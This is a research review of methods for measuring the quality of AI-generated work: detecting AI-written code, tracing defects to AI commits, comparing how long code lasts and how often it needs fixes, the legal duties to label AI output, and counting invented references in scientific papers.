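A classifier tries to label each item separately. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained one on Python functions, which are small, self-contained blocks of code, in *Who is using AI to code?* Most of their human-written examples came from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To make matching AI examples, they had one model describe each human-written function in English and a second model write a function from the description.

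In tests on new examples, the classifier had an AUC of 0.964, meaning it would score a random AI-written function higher than a random human-written one about 96% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. *Who is using AI to code?*, in the version published in *Science* (2026), applies the classifier to real projects and estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US. The data in the earlier version end in 2024, so today's share may be much higher.

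Those tests used functions that came entirely from a person or entirely from a model. Real commits mix the two, and Horikawa and colleagues found them much harder to classify. They removed AI agents' signatures from commits in 1,226 repositories and tested several detectors on projects they had not seen before. The best AUC was 0.859. Agents had signed 5.9% of the commits, and when the best detector flagged a commit as AI work, it was right only 33% of the time. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been AI work that nobody had signed, so the true figure could be higher.

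Most of the detectors' success came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message has 73 words, compared with 10 for a typical human one. When the researchers compared Claude Code commits with human commits of similar size and message length, the AUC of their main detector fell to 0.543, barely better than guessing. Detectors also go out of date. The AUC for Copilot dropped from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of its commits carried a standard template. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, is more hopeful that agents have recognisable habits. But that study used 33,596 pull requests from five known agents, and telling known agents apart is easier than finding AI work among mostly human work.

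Suppose AI work has 12 defects per 1,000 items and human work has 10, a true excess of 20%. If an analyst used the best detector, which also missed about half of the signed agent commits, the work it flagged would have only about 6% more defects than the rest. A detector that favours large changes could also produce an excess where none exists, because large changes have more room for defects.

### Provider logs

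AI providers are in the best position to record exact model versions. For each request, a provider can log the account, model, time, prompt and output. Unlike public traces and voluntary declarations, these logs also supply the denominator.

The log ends when the output reaches the customer, so it does not show whether a law firm used a contract summary, corrected it or lost money because of it. It also does not cover rival providers, or models that firms run on their own computers. Logs can have gaps, such as the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's human feedback platforms.

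Prompts may include medical notes, trade secrets or a client's draft contract, so customers have good reason to want them deleted quickly. Providers also have reason to keep usage and failure rates private, since competitors and opposing lawyers would find them useful. Some totals do become public. According to Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Outsiders cannot use such a figure to check whether the AI-written code had more defects than the rest.

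A provider can store less by keeping only a fingerprint of each output, a short code calculated from it. The provider could later confirm that it had produced a document, even though it hadn't kept the text. But an exact fingerprint stops matching if someone changes a single comma, and versions that tolerate edits risk false matches. The EU code makes fingerprinting and logging optional. The first draft had required them "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields.

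### How missing labels hide a difference

All these gaps make it harder to see a real difference in quality. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 pieces of work with the same defect rates as before, 12 per 1,000 for AI work and 10 per 1,000 for human work. Suppose also that 28% of the AI work is labelled, the share that Barrak and colleagues found among pull requests with some trace of AI. If the analyst compares the labelled work with everything else, the unlabelled AI work raises the defect rate of the comparison group.

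| | AI does half the work | AI does 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled AI items | 140 | 252 |
| Unlabelled AI items | 360 | 648 |
| Human items | 500 | 100 |
| Defects per 1,000 labelled items | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Defects per 1,000 other items | 10.8 | 11.7 |
| Apparent excess | 11% | 2% |

In general, if r is the true ratio of defect rates and m is the share of the unlabelled group that is really AI work, then

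apparent ratio = r ÷ [1 + m × (r − 1)]

In the table, m is 42% when AI does half the work and 87% when it does 90%. As AI spreads, the apparent excess shrinks from 11% to 2% even though the quality of the work and people's labelling habits stay the same. Someone comparing the figures from year to year could easily conclude that AI had improved. Purely human work also becomes scarcer, which is a problem even when every label is correct.

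An analyst who knows m can reverse the calculation by dividing the apparent difference in defect rates by 1 − m. With AI doing 90% of the work, the apparent difference is 0.27 defects per 1,000, and dividing by 0.13 brings it back to about 2. The division also multiplies random error by more than seven. If the analyst mistakenly put m at 80% instead of 87%, the corrected excess would be about 13% instead of 20%. Population estimates like the one from vocabulary could help supply m, but they often disagree by far more than seven percentage points.

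The calculation assumes that labelled AI work is typical of all AI work, which is doubtful. Barrak and colleagues estimate that disclosed agents created new infrastructure in 34% of their pull requests, compared with 20% for silent agents. Wasteful configurations were most common in pull requests that created infrastructure, appearing in about 39% of those by agents and 40% of those by humans. Modifications, fixes and upgrades rarely introduced any. A comparison that ignored the type of task would therefore make disclosed agents look worse than silent ones even if both worked equally well.

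The bias can also run the other way. Suppose reviewers check labelled AI work so carefully that it ends up with 10 defects per 1,000, the same as human work. If AI work as a whole averages 12, the unlabelled AI work must have 12.8. If AI does half the work, the labelled items will have about 10% fewer defects than the rest. The analyst would get the direction of the effect wrong, and correcting for m alone would not fix it.

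Unrecorded AI use makes a finding of no difference harder to interpret. In 2,645 pairs of agent and human pull requests from the same repositories, Barrak and colleagues found that 10.4% of the agents' and 10.3% of the humans' introduced a wasteful configuration. The odds ratio was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.25, which includes a 20% increase in the odds. Barrak and colleagues acknowledge that undetected AI use among the human pull requests would push the result towards no difference.

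The comparison is harder still when people and AI both work on the same code. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests underwent further changes, including bug fixes. With a yes-or-no label, all of that counts as AI work, although a person may have introduced or removed a defect. The label may still be useful for judging how AI performs with normal human supervision, but it is much less useful for judging whether the model itself has declined, because people may be correcting more of its mistakes.

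### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied to newly marketed systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Act exempts tools to the extent that they only assist with standard editing, which is probably what many scientists use AI for.

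Code may also go unmarked. The law firm William Fry, in *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, reads the EU's guidelines as leaving source code outside the marking duty, because they treat it as a technical output that is unlikely to mislead people. Documentation that the same system writes would still need a mark. The guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July require coding agents, but not simple code completion tools, to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. This notice informs the user but leaves nothing in the code for a later analyst to find.

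The Act's logging duties are narrower, covering only high-risk AI systems. These systems must record events automatically, and both their providers and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and access to essential services among the high-risk fields, so a system that screens job applicants would probably fall under these rules. A general chatbot that summarises contracts for a business usually would not. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates.

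Six months is also short for this purpose. If a misread contract clause costs a firm money after a year, the log may already be gone. And the duty to keep logs does not give outside researchers a right to see them.

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025, require more detail in that the hidden label in a file's metadata must identify the service provider and include a content number. That could help investigators trace a file, but neither the Chinese label nor the EU mark has to record the human edits an analyst would need to know about.

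### A minimum record

A workable record can be short. For the payroll software, it might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Work item | A random code for this release of the software |
| AI use | Yes, no or unknown |
| System and version | The product and the exact model behind it |
| Date | When the AI did the work |
| Task | Calculating holiday pay |
| AI's share | None, some, most or all of the final lines |
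| Human changes | None, light edits or a rewrite, and who reviewed it |

The "unknown" option matters because most of the bias above comes from treating unlabelled work as human. The AI tool can fill in the system, version and date automatically, which makes it less tempting to leave them out. Horikawa and colleagues recommend recording attribution at commit time, because no detector can reliably recover it later. Khosravani and Mockus argue for a standard line in commits, like the "Signed-off-by" line that many projects already use. Tools that squash commits would have to carry the line into the combined commit.

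The organisations that hold the data could run researchers' queries and return only totals, as in the FDA's Sentinel system, so outside researchers would not need to see the contracts or payslips. Each payroll firm would file corrected payslips under the same random code as the software release. A researcher could then ask every firm how many payslips each model version had handled and how many needed correction. Firms would withhold any total small enough to identify a person. If one organisation holds the record of AI use and another holds the outcome, as with a law firm and its client, a trusted third party could match the codes and then delete them.

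The system would also need audits of its labels. Auditors could draw a random sample of items marked "no" or "unknown" and, with the firms' permission, compare them with provider logs. They would miss uses that left no log, so the result would be a minimum. If 420 of 1,000 such items were AI work, m would be at least about 42%, with a margin of error of three points. If the labelled work was typical, an analyst could then correct a measured excess of 11% to roughly 20%.

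## Tracing software defects to AI-written code

Software offers the best chance of tracing a harm to the AI work that caused it, because version history records both who wrote a line of code and who later fixed it. If payroll software underpays part-time staff, for example, someone complains and a developer corrects the formula for holiday pay. An analyst can then work back from that correction to the original formula and see who wrote it.

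### From a fix back to its cause

Researchers usually trace a defect to the commit that introduced it with a method called SZZ, after the initials of its three inventors. The analyst first finds a commit that fixed a defect, by looking for commit messages that mention a bug or for links from bug reports and security advisories. Comparing the code before and after the fix shows which lines it changed or removed. The "blame" command in Git, the program that keeps most version histories, shows which commit last touched each of those lines before the fix. SZZ treats that commit as the source of the defect. To study AI-written code, the analyst then checks that commit for an AI tool's signature and judges whether the commit actually caused the defect.

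The history of the holiday-pay formula, which fits on one line of code, might look like this:

| Commit | Made by | Change to the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Writes the formula with the wrong number of working days |
| 2 | AI agent | Renames a variable |
| 3 | Developer | Corrects the number of days |

Git blame shows commit 2 because the agent changed the line last, so anyone relying on it would attribute a developer's mistake to the AI. If the agent had gotten a formula wrong and a developer had later renamed a variable in it, they would attribute the agent's mistake to the developer.

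The earlier steps also fail. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites research on how often. In five projects, 33.8% of bug reports were mislabeled. In a widely cited study of programming languages, 36% of the commits that keyword rules identified as bug fixes were not fixes. Line-by-line blame finds the commit that introduced a piece of code in 75% to 91% of cases. If 36% of the supposed fixes are not fixes, and blame is right for 80% of the rest, only about half of traces end at a commit that introduced a fault.

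A mislabeled commit can make AI-written code look more defective than it is. In lingo.dev, an open-source translation tool, keyword rules counted one commit as a bug fix because its message began with "fix:", but the commit only restyled 128 lines to pass an automatic check. Devin, an agent that its maker describes as an autonomous software engineer, had written all 128 lines, so an analyst who trusted the label would have wrongly counted them as faulty code from Devin.

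Blame also needs an old line to trace, so it fails when a fix only adds code, such as a missing permission check. Even a perfect trace does not establish what caused the defect. For example, tax rules may have changed after the AI wrote the formula.

### Vibe Security Radar

Georgia Tech SSLab's public tracker, *Vibe Security Radar*, applies the whole chain to security flaws. ("Vibe coding" means letting AI write software with little checking.) Its pipeline starts with public advisories, which announce flaws and often give them numbers in the international CVE catalogue, and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. A language model reads the fix, describes the flaw and picks out the relevant files, and the pipeline runs blame only on those files. It then searches the blamed commits for the signatures of 40 AI tools, ignoring ordinary automation bots. Finally, the model judges whether each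 AI-signed commit actually introduced the flaw, which should catch cases like the renamed variable. The lab warns that it uses a lightweight model for this, which may misjudge borderline cases.

The lab had confirmed 74 cases when its founder, Hanqing Zhao, spoke to Infosecurity Magazine. Monthly disclosures rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to the magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. By March 24, Georgia Tech SSLab had listed 78 AI-linked flaws, 43 of them of high or critical severity, out of 46,831 advisories.

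The true number is almost certainly higher. Only 24% of the advisories, or about 11,200, came with a fix, and the pipeline can't trace a flaw without one. It also detects AI work only if that work left a signature. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant whose developers rely heavily on vibe coding. It has more than 300 advisories, but the developers have removed most traces of AI tools, so the lab can confirm only around 20 cases, which is still more than a quarter of the 74. Zhao estimates that the real total across open-source software is five to ten times what the lab detects, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. That is an informed guess, since nobody knows how many of OpenClaw's other flaws are in AI-written code.

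None of these figures measures how often AI-written code contains flaws. The 78 flaws make up about 0.7% of those with a known fix, while Claude Code alone accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub in a single month of early 2026, by Zhao's figure. The gap between these percentages is weak evidence that AI code is safer, because many of the other flaws were probably in code that people wrote before coding agents existed, and flaws in this year's AI code may take years to surface.

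The rise from six to 35 may simply reflect growing use, since signed Claude Code commits in heavily used packages rose about twentyfold between December and March. Calculating a rate would require a denominator, such as the number of AI-written commits in use and how long they had been in use. Interpreting that rate would require a baseline from human commits of the same age that had gone through the same checks.

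Claude Code appears in the list more often than any other tool, and Zhao says this is mostly because it always leaves a signature. Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. Suppose two tools each cause 50 flaws, but one signs all its commits and the other signs one in ten. The tracker would show 50 flaws for the first tool and five for the second. If customers read the list as a safety ranking, the makers of the first tool would have a good reason to stop signing its commits, which would make the records worse.

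### Faults that a program can find

Researchers can look for flaws without waiting for someone to discover them by using static analysis, in which a program scans code for known bad patterns without running it. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) scanned the code before and after each of about 302,600 commits in 6,299 GitHub projects, each signed by one of five AI assistants. They counted a new warning as an issue the AI had introduced if it appeared on a line that the commit had changed.

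They found 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were "code smells" such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Another 4.7% were security issues, and 6.0% were errors that could make a program fail. In one of Intel's projects, for example, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. A maintainer fixed the error more than three weeks later.

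Of the issues that the researchers could track, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the project. The share was similar for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) and those less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that developers remove most issues early or not at all, although the projects in the two age groups may also differ. In a sample checked by hand, about 86% of the issues were real, and about 85% of the scan's labels for whether an issue had survived were correct.

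Liu and colleagues did not include a human comparison group because they could not have been sure that unsigned commits were human, so the 22.7% could be better or worse than the figure for human code. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The number of surviving issues passed 100,000 by February 2026, but about half of the commits were less than three months old, so much of that growth reflects growing use.

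### Fixes that follow AI-written changes

A scan would not detect a plausible formula that gives the wrong holiday pay. Somebody has to find and fix that kind of fault, so other researchers count the fixes that follow a code change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines bug fixes that followed AI-written code at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. The data covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, and the company labelled the ones that AI had written. The study compared AI-labelled pull requests with the same developer's other pull requests from the same month, adjusting for size. After an AI-labelled change, the developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week.

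People were busier in general after using AI, so that increase is not by itself good evidence of worse code. The developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which faulty code gives nobody a reason to do. He and colleagues estimated the gap between the two effects directly and found 0.3 points (p = 0.78), or 0.6 points over two weeks (p = 0.63).

This check is clever and worth copying in any study that counts follow-up fixes, but it is imprecise. The p-value implies a margin of error of about two points either way, so the check could have missed a modest excess of fixes. The data did not show which files each change modified, so a repair to unrelated code counted as a fix and a repair by a colleague did not.

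Human reviewers at the company also checked a smaller share of pull requests over the study period, down from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A flat count of fixes is therefore less reassuring, because more defects may have gone unnoticed.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, linked changes to their repairs more closely. They looked for fixes that touched the same file within 30 days, then had human annotators or a language model check whether each fix repaired the specific change. Although 22.9% of agents' pull requests had a possible fix, only 4.5% had a confirmed one. Over a shared period, 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of human ones had a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10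 to 2.39).

That is better evidence of a real difference, but it lacks the comparison with new features. In 69.6% of the confirmed fixes, the agent that made the fix had also made the original change. Some agents may complete a task in stages and describe the later stages as fixes. Rahman and colleagues looked at 20 commits in which Devin had modified its own code and found that 14 were part of the original task. The confirmation step should have removed many such cases, though perhaps not all.

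### Eighty-eight analyses of the same code

Another way to judge code is by how long it lasts before someone changes it. GitClear reported that as AI assistants spread, developers were revising or reverting more of their new lines within two weeks. The company sells tools for measuring programmers' work, so it benefits from concern about code quality. If AI caused the increase, code written by AI agents should not last as long as human code.

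Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested this in *Will It Survive?* and found the opposite when they gave each pull request equal weight, with people modifying agents' lines later than human lines. When they gave each line equal weight, they found no significant difference. In their November follow-up, Rahman and colleagues used the same 854,139 lines, from 2,802 pull requests in 215 projects, to test how much the result depended on such choices. Developers had merged the code before August 2025, and the researchers followed it until the end of that year.

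They used the hazard ratio, which compares the chance that an agent's line changes on a given day with the chance for a human's line, among lines that nobody has changed yet. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.5 means the agent's line is 50% more likely to change that day. They analysed Devin separately from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, four agents that work under closer human supervision. For each group they ran 44 analyses, half comparing code across all projects and half only within the same project.

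The analyses differ partly in how they track a line of code as its file changes. Inserting a line at the top of a file renumbers every line below it, so a program that tracks lines by number may record them all as modified. In a hand-checked sample, only 35.9% of the modifications that such a program reported were real. A program that tracked the line itself was right 98.7% of the time.

The choice of files also affects the results. Projects often store code that tools generate and replace all of it whenever they rebuild it. Human pull requests contained 96% of these generated lines, most of them in a single file. Including such files made agents' code look far more durable, since 46.5% of human lines changed during the study, compared with about 21% of agents' lines. Without them, the human figure was 25.0%.

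The result for Devin depends heavily on what counts as one unit, because a single pull request to a project called pdfme supplied 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of everything Devin had contributed. Only 4.8% of those lines changed.

| How Devin's code counts | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 |
| Each line counts once, without the pdfme pull request | 1.42 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 |
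| Each block of added lines counts once | 1.56 |

Each of these ways of counting is valid. The first describes the average line, and the third describes the average contribution. A reader who saw only one of them could conclude that Devin's code lasts longer than human code or that it needs changing sooner, depending on which one they saw.

The choice that mattered most was how to calculate the uncertainty. When a project reformats its code, one commit can modify thousands of lines. An analyst who treats those lines as independent counts one decision as thousands of pieces of evidence. Clustering the errors by repository avoids this by allowing for the links between lines in the same project. For the first row of the table, it widens the 95% confidence interval from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89. Across the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with human code from all projects, it changed most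 of the verdicts:

| Treatment of errors | Devin's code lasted longer | No clear difference | Modified sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line or other unit independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Clustered by pull request | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Clustered by repository | 1 | 18 | 3 |

To test whether chance could explain three verdicts out of 22, the researchers randomly shuffled the labels among the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses each time. Shuffled labels produced at least three "modified sooner" verdicts in 35% of the runs. Even the 15 was less striking than it looks, because random labels produced an equal or higher count about 9% of the time when every unit was treated as independent.

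Some of the evidence against Devin is a little stronger. The nine verdicts in the middle row were more than shuffling would usually produce, but they came from clustering by pull request, which ignores links between pull requests to the same project. Among pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up, eight analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner even after clustering by repository, a count just beyond what chance would usually produce. But the researchers added that comparison after seeing their other results, so it needs confirming on new data.

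None of the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code only with human code in the same projects found a clear difference. This does not show that the two are equal, because only 31 projects contained both, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about threefold.

The result for the four supervised agents was much more robust. In 24 of the 44 analyses of these agents, their code lasted longer than human code. Another 19 showed no clear difference, and in one the agents' code changed sooner. Random labels rarely produced such a pattern. Copilot accounts for most of the effect, with a hazard ratio of 0.65 within the same projects.

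Even so, bad code can go unchanged because nobody needs to open the file or nobody has found the fault. The Vibe Security Radar's March 2026 list includes a flaw in pdfme that it links to Devin. A low rate of modification would not have revealed that flaw, whether or not it arrived in the giant pull request.

### Do more of the changes repair bugs?

A count of changes to code mixes repairs with improvements, so the reason for each change matters more than the number. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and sorted later changes by purpose. Overall, lines written by AI agents were about as likely to change as lines written by humans (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But agents' lines were more likely to undergo corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes (hazard ratio 1.49,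 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

Xia and Miller compared code within the same projects and clustered their errors by repository, so the problem behind Devin's 15 verdicts does not affect their result. The weak point of their study is how they decided which changes were repairs. They classified changes with rules, used a language model for unclear cases, and checked the results against one researcher's judgement on 100 commits. Agreement was 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

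Rahman and colleagues repeated the design on their own data, sorting the changes in two ways. Agents' code seemed to need fewer repairs than human code when they sorted mainly by keywords (hazard ratio 0.68), but more when they sorted with language models (1.37). The finding is fragile because its direction changed with the sorting method, though neither result was statistically significant.

Rahman and colleagues' estimate from language models deserves more weight than their estimate from keyword rules. The language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other (around 0.7, against 0.68), while the keyword rules agreed poorly (0.38). The language-model estimate is close to Xia and Miller's. But when Rahman and colleagues counted commits instead of lines and corrected for the models' mistakes, about 24% of the commits that modified code were repairs, whether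 Devin, a supervised agent or a human had written the code.

Xia and Miller also used static analysis, which does not depend on sorting changes, and found 1.14 times as many security warnings per line in agents' code as in human code, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they had a human comparison group, although any untraced AI code in that group would tend to shrink the measured difference.

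Together, these studies suggest that agents' code in open-source projects has probably needed more repair than human code, perhaps a third to a half more. The company that He and colleagues studied may be an exception, or its records may have been too coarse to show the difference. Review could explain some of the variation. In Xia and Miller's data, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review was associated with about 6% more changes to agents' code, relative to human code. But this is a correlation, and it covers all changes, not just repairs.

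### What defect data can detect now

Defect records can already link particular security flaws to AI-written commits if the commit carries a signature and someone has published a fix. With a year of data from a couple of hundred projects, they can also reveal a large gap between AI and human work. Judging by the confidence interval in Xia and Miller's study, a similar study would have an 80% chance of detecting a 65% increase in bug fixes but would usually miss a 20% increase.

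Detecting whether an update made a model worse would also require comparing code from the new version with code from the old one. None of these studies does this, because they compare AI code with human code. In a similar test of productivity, He and colleagues looked for jumps in output after three model releases. The company's logs did not record which model each developer had used, and every release coincided with a steep rise in use. When the researchers tested an invented release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as some of the real ones. An analyst looking for a jump in defects after a release would face the same problem.

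The results also arrive late. Rahman and colleagues' November 2026 study covers code that developers merged before August 2025, and AI companies have replaced their models several times since then.

Static analysis is probably the fastest way to get a usable signal, because no one has to discover the fault first. Liu and colleagues found that 9.1% of AI-signed commits introduced at least one issue. If commits named the exact model version, an analyst could calculate that figure for each version within days of its release, comparing similar tasks in the same projects. Scans would quickly reveal a release that began leaving constants undefined, but they would miss one that began getting the rules on holiday pay wrong, and that error would first come to light when someone corrected a payslip.

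## Retractions and invented references in scientific papers

Scientific journals also keep a public record of their mistakes. A journal can retract a paper by publishing a notice that readers should not rely on it. If AI were making research less reliable, retractions should eventually increase, but they come slowly, and their rate was rising long before chatbots existed. Researchers have learned more by counting references to papers that do not exist.

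### How a journal comes to retract a paper

In September 2025, the journal PNAS published a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain. The journal's editors later noticed references they could not verify. Li and Mei recount in *谁的锅？* (2026) that the commentary's authors admitted using Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of index numbers into formatted references without checking the result. Most of the dozen or so references matched nothing in public databases. PNAS retracted the commentary in July 2026, just over nine months after publishing it. The commentary's authors had also broken the journal's rules by using AI to draw a figure.

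A retraction requires someone to notice a fault and editors to judge it serious enough. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) explains that corrections are for minor errors, while retractions are for flaws that invalidate the findings or for misconduct such as plagiarism. Most large publishers belong to a body that issues common guidelines, but they apply these guidelines very differently.

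Oppenlaender analysed 46,087 retractions by ten publishers. About 39% of them cited problems with the results or conclusions, 31% plagiarism and 23% concerns about peer review (a notice can give several reasons). Elsevier had retracted about 4 in every 10,000 of its research papers, and Hindawi about 320 in every 10,000. The median time from publication to retraction ranged from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society, to more than four years at PLoS.

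These differences partly reflect how hard each publisher looks for problems. Hindawi's retractions jumped in 2022 and 2023, around the time that another publisher, Wiley, bought it and mass retractions followed. At ACM, a large computing society, 347 of the 354 retractions came in a single quarter of 2021, when it retracted two sets of conference proceedings. An analyst could mistake such clean-ups for a sudden decline in research.

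### Growth that began before chatbots

The number of retractions also rises when scientists publish more, so *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of each year's papers that journals have since retracted. Of 107 million papers published from 1992 to 2021, about 31,000 had been retracted. The share doubled about every 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 6.0) and was about 0.12% for papers from 2021.

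OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, too late to have caused this growth. Any AI effect has to be measured against the existing trend. If that trend continued, journals would eventually retract about 0.20% of the papers from 2025, a rate almost two-thirds higher than for 2021, even without any contribution from AI.

Venturini and colleagues cannot tell how much of the growth comes from worse research and how much from better detection. The median lag between publication and retraction fell from about 21 years for papers from 1992 to about two years for papers from the last decade of the data. They read this as a sign of faster detection, but part of the fall is an artefact, because a paper from 2020 is too recent to have a 21-year lag.

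Retractions are a poor warning signal, even if they lag publication by only two years. With that lag, more than half of the January 2025 papers that will eventually be retracted would not yet have been retracted by December 2026.

Readers often spot problems before journals retract a paper. On the website PubPeer, anyone can comment on a published paper. According to Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, 20,784 papers had comments there before journals retracted them. These make up about a third of all papers retracted since PubPeer opened in 2012. The median time from first comment to retraction was 10 months, according to Retraction Watch, but this excludes papers on which journals never acted. Delgado-Quirós examined the editorial response to 17,244 papers with PubPeer comments and found that only 21.5% of those that deserved an editorial notice had received one.

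A retraction also does not stop people from using a paper. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) randomly sampled 397 retracted papers and found that 53% had been cited in works published at least a year after the retraction.

### Matching 111 million references

Invented references become public when a paper is published, so analysts can count them without waiting for complaints. A chatbot that is not looking anything up can invent a reference by attaching real researchers' names to a plausible, made-up title. In experiments from 2023 to 2025, models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied, depending on the model and task. But the experiments left out the paper's author, who may catch invented references before publication.

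*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, estimates how many invented references authors fail to catch. The team collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives, covering January 2020 to August 2025. They searched for each title in two large indexes of academic work and matched 95.1%. They then used a language model to help remove entries that were not academic works and repair titles that software had misread, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. They looked for the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

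Many of the references that still had no match were probably real, since some works appear in no index and some titles get garbled in processing. People also cited non-existent papers before chatbots were common. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) traced one such reference to papers dated 2019 and 2021.

Zhao and colleagues therefore did not label any single reference as invented. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, so they used it as a baseline for ordinary errors and attributed the excess to AI:

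estimated share invented = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

For instance, if 1.00% of references went unmatched in the earlier years and 1.39% do now, a batch of 100,000 now has 1,390 unmatched references. About 1,000 of these are ordinary failures and 390 are excess. Nobody can tell which 390 are excess, but each unmatched reference has a 28% chance of being one of them.

| Archive | Main contents | Share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
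|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics and computing preprints | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science and law preprints | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

A preprint is a paper posted before peer review. The team estimates that the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, with the last four months extrapolated. Nearly two-thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where the team checked a 10% random sample of papers.

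The errors were spread across many papers, with few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A few careless authors with wholly fabricated reference lists could not have produced that pattern.

### How strongly does the excess point to AI?

The timing fits, but many things changed after 2022, so comparing fields gives better evidence. Zhao and colleagues estimated AI use from the vocabulary of arXiv abstracts and found that subfields with more of it also had more invented references (r = 0.441). That correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. The same relationship held across individual papers.

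Some of the rise may come from a change in who writes papers. Senior authors on affected arXiv papers had 62% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers, and by 2025 their output had nearly doubled relative to the comparison group. If less experienced authors write a growing share of papers, the error rate will rise even if nobody becomes more careless. AI may still be responsible indirectly, by letting those authors write more.

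The calculation also assumes that the rate of ordinary failures stays constant. If that rate had risen from 1.00% to 1.10% in the example above, perhaps because authors were citing more works that the indexes had not yet listed, the estimate would drop from 0.39% to 0.29%.

Two other weaknesses make the estimate too low. The team accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers cited it, so the count would miss an invented title that enough authors had copied. A real title with invented authors also counted as a match. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) gives an example from computing education research in which the title and venue were correct but none of the named authors had written the paper.

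That study checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed that 30 were invented. At SIGCSE TS, one of the field's main conferences, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. These counts are small, but they also rise, and they do not depend on a baseline.

### What moderation and peer review let through

ArXiv's moderators screen submissions before posting them, though not specifically for false references. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in those manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators evidently rejected a lot of poor work, but an estimated 78.8% of invented references still got through.

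The team checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references. About 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Peer review as a whole may catch somewhat more, because this figure excludes preprints that journals rejected. Rates of invented references were markedly lower in the tenth of journals with the highest impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, with no clear pattern between them.

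### The audit in The Lancet

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, became interested in the problem after an AI tool put an invented reference into a commentary he was preparing. He told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he knew the risk and had checked the references, but it was a journal editor who queried the invented one.

In May 2026, Topaz and four colleagues published a letter in The Lancet reporting their audit of references in 2.5 million open-access papers added to PubMed Central from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. Their software compared each reference that had an identifying number with the record for that number. Further filters, including a language model, then set aside harmless discrepancies such as shortened titles. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*,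 the team counted a reference as fabricated only if its title was missing from all four databases they searched.

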